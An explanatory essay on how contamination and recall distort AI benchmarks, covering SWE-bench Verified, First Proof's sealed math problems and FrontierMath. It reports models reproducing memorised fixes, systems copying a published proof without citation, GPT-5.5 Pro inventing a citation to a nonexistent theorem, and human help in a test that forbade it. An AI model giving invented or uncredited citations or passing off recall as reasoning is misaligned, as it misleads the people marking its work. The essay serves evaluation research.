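A model with web access can look up an answer if even one page contains a copy of the dataset or discusses the question. Looking up answers raises the score just as remembering them does, so a tester can't tell from the score alone which the model did. Testing again with search turned off shows how much the model depended on search, though some of the drop may come from losing legitimate uses, such as looking up the rules of an unfamiliar game.

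Kelly and colleagues did not let models use web search or code on Humanity's First Exam. Humanity's Last Exam excludes questions whose answers people could find by searching, according to Scale Labs. Excluding them protects a set only until someone posts the remaining answers. If a test is meant to evaluate a model with search, the tester should record every page the model opens and check which ones contain the answer.

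### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks based on real bugs in 12 open-source Python projects. The model has to write a fix, and hidden tests check whether it works. OpenAI released the set in August 2024 after software engineers reviewed 1,699 candidate tasks, three to a task. But the original fixes were already on GitHub, so the tasks were not new problems with unpublished solutions.

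OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on that benchmark. One reason is that many of the hidden tests are unfair. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required details that the description didn't mention, such as a function called *get_annotation*. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out.

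These percentages amount to about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the full set. A model that solved every sound task and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room for legitimate improvement. Faulty tasks were much more common among the tasks that models fail (59.4%) than in the full set (16%), although the engineers didn't review the other 362 tasks, which may also contain faults.

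The other reason is contamination, which faulty tests make worse. If a test requires a name that the description doesn't mention, a model that has memorized the original fix has a large advantage over one that works out its own. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that seemed almost impossible. One of them, a task on the Django software, required a parameter called *edit_only*. In its chain of thought, the model recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2.

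To look for more cases, OpenAI had GPT-5 question a chat version of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced details of some original fixes or task descriptions. GPT-5 had been given the original fixes and might have given hints, so another model checked the strongest cases for hints.

Some of the published examples are stronger evidence than others. Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's identification code and reproduced both the bug report's details and the fix. GPT-5.2 received a hint that the software shouldn't query its database when the username is missing, and it correctly added that the same applies to a missing password. OpenAI calls this reply the exact fix, but the model put the new lines too early in the function. The examples are good evidence that the models had trained on some of the tasks, but OpenAI doesn't estimate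 how much this raised their scores.

OpenAI advises benchmark publishers to password-protect their files and developers to filter their training data for canary strings, which are unique pieces of text that mark a file as test material. Both measures fail if someone copies the questions without the password or the string. For the longer term, OpenAI favours tests that experts write privately, such as its own GDPVal, although it notes that these take a lot of resources. In the meantime, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, another set of programming tasks. The same method of questioning revealed fewer and milder signs of contamination there, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word.

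## Research problems with withheld proofs

Mathematicians routinely produce new problems with unpublished solutions. While working toward a theorem, they prove smaller results, called lemmas, and the paper can take months to come out. Until then, no model can have had access to the proofs. First Proof, a project run by university mathematicians, uses such results to test AI systems. By October 2026 it had tried three batches of ten problems each. No other project has tested this method as thoroughly.

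### The first batch and its sealed answers

On 5 February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues posed ten questions in *First Proof*. Each came from the research of one of the eleven authors, who had a proof of roughly five pages or less. They posted encrypted proofs, let anyone try the questions for about a week, and then released the readable version. Because anyone could keep a copy of the encrypted file, the authors could hardly change an answer after seeing what the models had produced.

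The authors allowed web search because the answers were not supposed to be online. Keeping the questions from AI companies was harder. The authors had tried about 20 candidate questions on models from Google and OpenAI. They switched off the setting that lets a company train on chats, but Google still kept the chats for 3 days and OpenAI for 30. As the authors understood the terms, OpenAI could keep anonymised chats for longer, and Google could keep chats that its human reviewers had read for up to three years. The tests may therefore have exposed the questions, but probably not the proofs, which the authors tried to keep private.

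Some of the questions turned out to be closer to published work than intended. Martin Hairer had posted a very short sketch of the proof for Question 1 on his website, and GPT-5.2 Pro cited it as if it were a detailed proof. Question 9 was a variant of a theorem its author had published in 2024. In the team's tests, the public models solved only Questions 9 and 10, and the main idea for Question 10 was also in an existing paper.

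The companies did better, but under conditions nobody could check. Howlett (2026), in *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, reports that OpenAI spent the week running unreleased models with "expert feedback" from mathematicians, although the rules forbade human mathematical input. According to Silicon Reckoner's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, OpenAI said it had sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked promising in earlier attempts. Such suggestions are real help, because much of the work of proving something is knowing which failed attempts to retry.

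A month later, *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* (Howlett, 2026) reported five apparently correct proofs from OpenAI and six from Google DeepMind's system Aletheia, though experts still disagreed about one of Google's. Together, the two companies had at least partly solved eight of the ten problems, while all users of public models combined had solved three. The difference could be due to better unreleased models, better software around the models, or human help. Google said that nobody had intervened in its attempts, but the organisers could not confirm this.

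The models' answers were also hard to mark because they contained mistakes deep in long calculations and overstated the theorems they cited. The mathematician Daniel Litt told Howlett that the models had produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage" along with perhaps eight solutions.

### Tighter rules in the second batch

For *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) invited other mathematicians to submit problems with proofs of up to eight pages. Contributors agreed not to work for AI companies from March to September 2026, and not to discuss their problems with any AI system except under zero data retention, which means the provider doesn't store the query. Before the tests, each contributor wrote a statement of what was new in the proof and how hard it had been to find.

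The contributors then tried their problems on several models under zero data retention, partly to search the literature. One model immediately reduced a problem to a published result, and the answer to another problem followed quickly from a reference that a model found. The organisers dropped both problems. Gilbert, in *First Proof, Second Proof*, puts the number of questions at about 20, so published work nearly answered roughly one in ten of the problems that specialists had offered as new.

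The models solved none of the ten remaining problems, so the set has some of the bias that comes from selecting problems that models fail. GPT-5.5 Pro was left out of this stage because it was not available with zero data retention, though it was tested later.

The organisers ran the tests themselves between 28 May and 1 June. Each system received all ten problems and had 24 hours to return its proofs, with no further contact. This removed nearly all doubt about whether humans helped during the test. Three of the four systems were harnesses, meaning software that splits up a problem, calls a model many times and checks the results. The fourth was GPT-5.5 Pro with a single prompt.

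Thirty experts, three for each problem, then met for two days to mark 39 solutions. The organisers gave the solutions animal names, such as Ocelot and Badger, so the experts didn't know which system had written each one. Two or three experts read each solution and rated it as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or fit only for rejection. The first two ratings were passes. A mathematical gap counted as minor if the expert would trust a specialist to fix it without a second review. Nature described the test as the first to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal marking by mathematicians.

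### Results of the second and third batches

In June, at least one system got a pass on seven of the ten problems. In October, at least one system solved every problem in the third batch. The table counts passes for June and correct solutions for October.

| Batch | System | Main model | Solved (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | ProofCouncil | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 |
| June 2026 | UCLA Moonshot Harness | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 |
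| June 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 |
| June 2026 | Princeton Momus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 |
| October 2026 | ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra Pro and others | 9 |
| October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| October 2026 | MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| October 2026 | Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| October 2026 | Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

Technical faults affected two of the June scores. ProofCouncil returned nothing for Problem 6 because of errors on OpenAI's servers. It probably would have solved the problem otherwise, since GPT-5.5 Pro did so on its own. Timeouts corrupted Momus's run, so its single pass is weak evidence about the Gemini model it uses.

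Spending more on computing did not always solve more problems. The UCLA harness cost $4,799 and solved the same five problems as a single prompt to GPT-5.5 Pro, which cost $117. ProofCouncil cost $3,186 and solved two problems that no other system solved.

First Proof (2026) reports that prices fell sharply in the third batch. GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems for $36 in total, while ProofCouncil solved nine for $1,888, about 52 times as much. A harness can also do worse than one of its base models. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists GPT-6 Astra among MerLean's base models, but MerLean solved three fewer problems than GPT-6 Astra did with one prompt.

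The third batch had longer proofs, up to 12 pages, and a different marking scheme. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) explains that the referees scored correctness from −1 to 1, counting a solution as correct at 0.5 or above. A problem left blank scored zero. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, a system should submit only when its answer is more likely right than wrong. Siege, which Anthropic supplied, left five problems blank and solved three of the other five, so its low total partly reflects caution.

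Humanize attempted the problems with Kimi K3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Humanize spent about $2,000, and every solution it submitted contained major errors. First Proof plans to test open-weight and closed systems separately in January 2027 to see how the open-weight ones fail.

Ten problems are enough to show some of these differences but not others. GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems that Humanize failed, and Humanize solved none that GPT-6 Astra failed. If the two were equally good, a split that one-sided would occur less than 2% of the time. But ProofCouncil's lead of two problems over GPT-6 Astra could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval is about 55% to nearly 100% for ProofCouncil's score of nine out of ten, and about 35% to 93% for GPT-6 Astra's seven out of ten.

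The rise between June and October is even harder to interpret. OpenAI's single-prompt entry went from five to seven, but the problems were new and the marking had changed. Nobody gave the June models the October problems under the same conditions. By the earlier estimate, detecting a 10-point difference would take about 29 batches on each side of the comparison.

### How close the solutions came to published work

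The clearest case of reuse is Problem 2 of the second batch, from the geometer Richard Schwartz. In 2025 he had published a proof that a smooth paper Möbius band, made by giving a strip a half twist and joining its ends, requires a strip more than √3 (about 1.73) times as long as it is wide. For First Proof he replaced the smooth paper with flat triangles that change shape in a prescribed way, so that a model couldn't simply quote his theorem. He expected a good graduate student who knew his paper to solve the new problem fairly quickly, but thought someone who didn't know it might need years.

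Three systems solved the problem, all by adapting Schwartz's published argument to the triangles. ProofCouncil followed his paper line by line in places, even using its labels T, B, D and H, but never cited it. Abouzaid and colleagues write that a journal would probably have rejected such a paper from a human at once. The UCLA harness also failed to cite Schwartz, though it cited two older authors on the subject. One referee, evidently Schwartz himself, called this "pretty shocking".

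The systems could download papers, so they may have found the proof during the test or remembered it from training. Either way, the proof alone would not have been enough to solve the problem. Momus applied the published theorem directly and failed because the theorem doesn't cover triangles that change shape. In the second half of its solution, ProofCouncil built a band from six triangles in a way that surprised the referees.

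Such cases differ in what the mathematician Terence Tao calls "the degree of contamination of the problem with prior literature". In *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), Tao complains that announcements of AI results often leave this out. *FrontierMath Erdős*, Epoch AI's set of open problems, treats it as a spectrum. At one end, the model reproduces a solution already in the literature. Towards the other, it applies or recombines known results in ways that can count as legitimate research. The four levels of novelty classify a problem before anyone tries it, but two solutions to the same problem can lie at different points on this spectrum.

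| What was already public | Example from First Proof | What the solver still had to do |
|---|---|---|
| A result that settles the problem | The two candidates dropped from the second batch | Find the result and apply it |
| A proof of a closely related theorem | Problem 2, second batch | Adapt the proof to a new setting |
| The main idea | Question 10, first batch | Recognise that it fits and work out the details |
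| General tools, as far as the referees knew | Problem 5, second batch | Build the argument |

Problem 5 is the best evidence for the last row. The task was to determine whether a certain random process can have more than one long-run equilibrium. The three contributors needed four to five weeks to show that it can't. ProofCouncil's proof cost $313, took a different approach, and established a stronger result along the way. All three referees rated the proof essentially flawless. GPT-5.5 Pro, working alone, cited a theorem as holding everywhere when it holds only almost everywhere, and so skipped the main difficulty.

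Solutions to Problem 9 also differed from the human proof and from each other. In Problem 3, ProofCouncil and the contributors found different partial answers. The problem starts with a set of weights that add up to 1. For each weight, a coin that lands heads with probability p decides whether to count it. For which p does the total reach p with probability at least p, whatever the weights? With three equal weights and p = 0.4, at least two coins must land heads, and the chance of that is:

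3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352

This is below 0.4, so the property fails for p = 0.4. The contributors had proved that it holds for all p up to 10⁻⁴⁶ by linking it to a known conjecture. ProofCouncil did not find this link, but it proved the property for p = 1/n for every positive integer n, and for p = 2/k for every integer k ≥ 6. The referees thought the second family was new. Neither answer is complete, since the property may well hold for every p up to 1/3. ProofCouncil still passed, so a problem counted as "solved" can be one on which a system made good partial progress.

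A proof that differs from the contributor's may not be new. Tammy Kolda, who wrote Question 10 of the first batch, thought the best solution from a model was better than her own because it needed less computation. She then searched for its main idea and found it in a 2016 paper. Abouzaid and colleagues include her comment that the paper may not be the only source.

*AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compares proofs by the earlier results they rely on, and finds nearly twice as much similarity between different AI runs as between AI and human proofs. This is another reason for caution, since a model's proof may differ from the human one simply because AI systems tend to draw on different parts of the literature than humans do.

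Similarity to the human proof is just as hard to interpret. On Problem 6 of the second batch, GPT-5.5 Pro used the same general strategy as the contributors' unpublished proof. It can't have copied that proof, so it either came up with the strategy itself or took it from older work that the contributors also knew.

Problem 7 concerned an object that its contributor believed nobody had defined before, so no model could have remembered facts about it. All four systems still found a correct counterexample. The problem was not very hard, though. The contributor and his co-authors found their own counterexample within a few hours, and the systems needed only standard methods once they understood the definition.

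### Missing and invented citations

Accurate citations would make this easier to judge by showing what a solution took from earlier work. In the second batch, the referees found missing or incorrect references in more than half of the solutions. On Problem 1, two systems used arguments similar to a technique by the mathematician Dan Turetsky without mentioning him. That problem was closer to the literature than its contributors had thought. They had taken several days to solve it, but a referee pointed out that an expert who knew Turetsky's work well could have done so in a few hours.

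A model can also invent a citation that makes it seem to be recalling a published result. GPT-5.5 Pro claimed to prove Problem 4 by citing a theorem from an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who contributed the problem. The theorem was essentially the statement to be proved, and it does not appear in Guth's paper. All three referees noticed this. A marker who didn't know the paper might have accepted the proof, or taken it as a sign that the problem was contaminated.

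Citations improved in the third batch but remained unreliable. First Proof reports that referees found the citations adequate in 4 of GPT-6 Astra's 10 solutions and 7 of ProofCouncil's. Three of the five systems, including these two, had web search turned on. Their high scores are therefore evidence that they can solve new problems when they can consult the literature, as mathematicians do, but not that they could solve them from memory and reasoning alone.

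### FrontierMath and long-term secrecy

First Proof keeps its problems secret for a few months and then publishes nearly everything, including the human proofs, the models' solutions, the referees' reports and the systems' logs. FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI, stays mostly private. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 338 problems, of which only 12 are public. A model submits a short program that returns the answer, often a whole number or a formula, so marking is automatic. Epoch AI can give the same problems to every new model, which First Proof can't do once it has published a batch.

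OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 core FrontierMath questions, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. It has all of the questions and their solutions, except for the solutions to 50 problems, which Epoch AI withholds. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about this arrangement. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that OpenAI verbally agreed not to train on the problems.

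None of this is evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement, but outsiders have to trust that it didn't. Comparing a model's score on the 50 questions with withheld solutions to its score on the other 250 provides a partial check. But if the model solved about half of each group, the difference between the two scores would have a standard error of nearly 8 percentage points, so a moderate amount of recall could go unnoticed. OpenAI also has the text of the 50 questions and could pay someone to solve them.

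Secrecy also made errors more likely to go unnoticed. Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, released in June, fixed 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, which together made up 42% of the set. For a year and a half, some models may have lost marks for correct answers, and readers who might have spotted the mistakes could not see the questions.

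Publishing a batch lets readers look for such mistakes and for earlier literature. Anyone can now compare ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 2 with Schwartz's paper. For testing a claim about recall, this openness seems more useful than being able to reuse the problems. A developer that needs comparable scores every few weeks to choose between versions of a model might reasonably prefer a fixed private set.

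First Proof also has financial ties to the companies it tests. The first batch had no funding, but the Foundation that runs the project has since accepted unrestricted donations from OpenAI and Anthropic. The Foundation says this money does not pay its editors or directors. As far as the published procedure shows, the donors also had no access to the solutions before the test, which is the more important difference from FrontierMath.

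### The cost of expert marking

Experts' time is probably the largest expense in First Proof. If all 30 referees in the second batch worked the full two days, they spent a combined day and a half or so on each of the 39 solutions. That excludes time spent by the contributors, the editors and the people who checked the human proofs. By comparison, GPT-6 Astra's attempt at a problem in the third batch cost less than $4. The first-batch authors estimate that a typical mathematician might produce only a few suitable questions a year.

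On Problem 8 of the second batch, the expert referees debated whether ProofCouncil's solution needed major revisions or deserved rejection. The solution relied on a "fact" that was not in the literature, though they thought it was probably true. They spent a long time trying to prove it but came up with only some ideas.

After publication, other developers can try the problems but can't easily repeat the marking. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* describes a system that attempted the third batch without internet access. Its developers had a second language model compare the results with the published answers, and they caution that this was not a review of the proofs. On a yes-or-no question, such a check could pass a worthless argument.

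*FrontierMath Erdős* needs neither secrecy nor expert marking, because its problems are unsolved and a computer checks each proof. In its main test, with a limit of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra resolved 2 of the 68 conjectures and four other models resolved none. Since both conjectures had been unsolved, the model could not have recalled a proof of either.

But a problem set this hard cannot rank the four models that scored zero, whereas every First Proof problem has a known proof of limited length. Computer verification also restricts the choice of problems, because the checking software must already contain the definitions needed to state them. A model may find a correct argument and still fail because it can't translate the argument into a form the software accepts. A verified proof can also take its main idea from an old paper, and only someone who knows the field is likely to notice.
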